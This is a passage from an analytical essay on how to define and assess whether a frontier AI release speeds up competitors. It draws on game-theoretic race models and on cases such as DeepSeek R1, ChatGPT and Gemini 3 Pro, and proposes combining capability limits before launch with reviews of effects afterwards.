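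Theory suggests that this could really happen. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. The frontier is the higher of their two capabilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$, while safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$. Whenever the frontier is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, firm $i$ earns

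$$\pi_i=e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}\qquad\text{with }\alpha>\beta>0$$

so its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Two firms that are level both do at least as well by keeping pace with safety research as by racing forever if the yearly risk from racing, averaged in a suitable way, is at least

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 4% a year and that safety research advances at half the maximum speed. Slowing to that speed costs each firm 2% of growth a year, which is worthwhile if racing carries a 2% yearly risk of disaster. The firms may still race, however. Over a middle range of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone. A new release might then start a race between firms that expect each other to race, but not between firms that don't.

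Publishing research can speed up other developers or slow them down, depending on whether they publish too. DeepSeek probably sped up its followers by publishing R1's method while other developers kept theirs secret. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which developers slow down if all of them publish their findings at once, because none of them can then get ahead.

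The best reply is that people are often responsible for reactions they could have predicted. A shop that halves its prices, for example, can expect its neighbours to do the same. This reply works only if rivals are reasonably predictable, and there is little evidence on that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which has people compete in a simplified two-player race, notes that direct empirical evidence is still limited.

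A second problem is that nobody can know a release's effect on the day it comes out, and sometimes not for years. The verdict on GPT-3 changed with the cut-off date. People can also agree about the events but disagree about their effect. In 2023 one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI three to five months closer, mainly by making OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner, and expected the effect to compound. A defender objected that the critic had confused earlier launches with faster research.

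Defenders of the definition can accept that it isn't useful as a rule on launch day. It can also take years to learn whether a medicine harms patients, but that doesn't make harm the wrong thing to ask about.

The definition is about causes, so a release can also meet it through publicity for which the developer is not to blame. Many people misunderstood DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. If their mistake had led an American company to double its research budget, R1 would have advanced the frontier under this definition. Blame depends on what the developer could have foreseen and controlled. DeepSeek had very little control over how investors interpreted a table in a technical report, while Google had full control over how it edited its Gemini video.

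The word "competitors" also covers several different groups. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that R1 made it easier for several kinds of users and developers to get an adequate substitute for American models, which shortened any advantage one American laboratory could gain by withholding its own. R1 probably helped followers much more than it helped the leading laboratories, so a verdict should specify which competitors it is about.

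### Objections to the capability-based definition

The most obvious objection to a narrow capability definition is that it misses products that redirect money and staff. By that definition, ChatGPT barely counts as an advance, though it was probably part of the reason Google merged its two main laboratories. It still seems better to keep the definition narrow and measure competitive effects separately. If the definition included everything that makes a system easier to use, a better app or a lower price would count as advancing the frontier, and the definition would no longer be about capability.

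Whether a reaction matched the capability gain also depends on the benchmark, as it did for Mythos and Devin. Choosing several tests in advance, including some for dangerous skills, stops a developer from later picking the best-looking result, but it misses skills that nobody thought to test.

Hidden models are harder to deal with. A company could keep every public release below the best model on the market while developing far stronger systems for its own use. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy of this kind makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In their model, if one firm secretly races for a time $L$ while the other keeps pace with safety research, the lead grows to

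$$(1-g)\times L$$

If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, a company that secretly races gets ahead by three months' worth of full-speed work. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to cheat. Defenders of a capability limit can answer that the limit should also cover internal models, but then someone outside the company has to be able to test them.

A limit on capability also ignores who gets the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares releasing a new model to everyone with giving it first to defenders, which leaves attackers one generation behind. It finds that the benefit depends on the gap between defenders and attackers rather than on how capable the model is. By that reasoning, a general launch of Mythos would have been a very different act from Anthropic's restricted launch, although both would show the same capability.

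### Using both definitions

A developer could use the capability-based definition before a launch and the effect-based one afterwards. Before the launch, it would publish a limit on how far a new model may exceed the best public one, and the tests it will use to measure this. It would delay any model over the limit or release it only to selected users. It would also write down what it expects rivals to do, so that it could not later claim to have expected whatever happened.

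Reviewers would then compare those forecasts with events, perhaps after three months, one year and two years. They would need accurate dates, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four for every model: when the developer announced it, when people could first use it online, when they could download the weights, and when a given group could run it. For Kimi K3, the first two came on the same day and the weights followed 11 days later. Reviewers would also need rivals' budgets and schedules, which a regulator or auditor might be able to see in confidence.

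The review could not undo a speed-up. Its use would be to change the limit, the access or the publicity for the next release.

ChatGPT would have stayed within any reasonable capability limit. But in its first week it got at least ten times as many users as OpenAI's staff had guessed. If their guess had been a written forecast, an error that large would have been a good reason to start the review early. By the end of February 2023, the reviewers could have concluded from Google's code red that ChatGPT was speeding up product launches and might be speeding up research. The merger of Google's laboratories, which is better evidence about research, came only in April.

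Even a three-month review would have come too late to affect GPT-4 much, since it was already running in Bing. So the combined test would have identified ChatGPT's effect without preventing most of it.

Gemini 3 Pro would have had the opposite problem. Suppose the limit is the pace of the existing trend, 14 ECI points a year. Gemini 3 Pro beat the record by 2.8 points, and the trend takes

$$\frac{2.8}{14}\times 365=73\text{ days}$$

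to rise that far. The previous record was 42 days old at the launch, so Google would have had to wait another 31 days, until 19 December 2025, or restrict access until then.

If Google alone had followed the rule, OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and taken the lead. Google would have lost customers, and the public would have waited about three weeks longer for a model of that quality. If OpenAI had also followed the rule, it would have had to hold back GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 4.8 points above the October record, until about 9 February.

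Gan finds the same contrast between one company's restraint and a common rule. In his illustrative model, three competing laboratories get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months. A common rule on how much they devote to research lengthens that period to 69 months, but restraint by one laboratory does not slow the race, because each of the others still gains as much from speeding up.

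The limit would have been very hard to enforce this precisely. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded it by 1.2 points, well within the error of a single ECI score, so Google could reasonably have argued that the model complied. A workable version would allow general gains of that size and set stricter limits for dangerous skills such as cyberattacks. The later review would have supported allowing Gemini 3 Pro's release, since the model probably had little effect on OpenAI's research.
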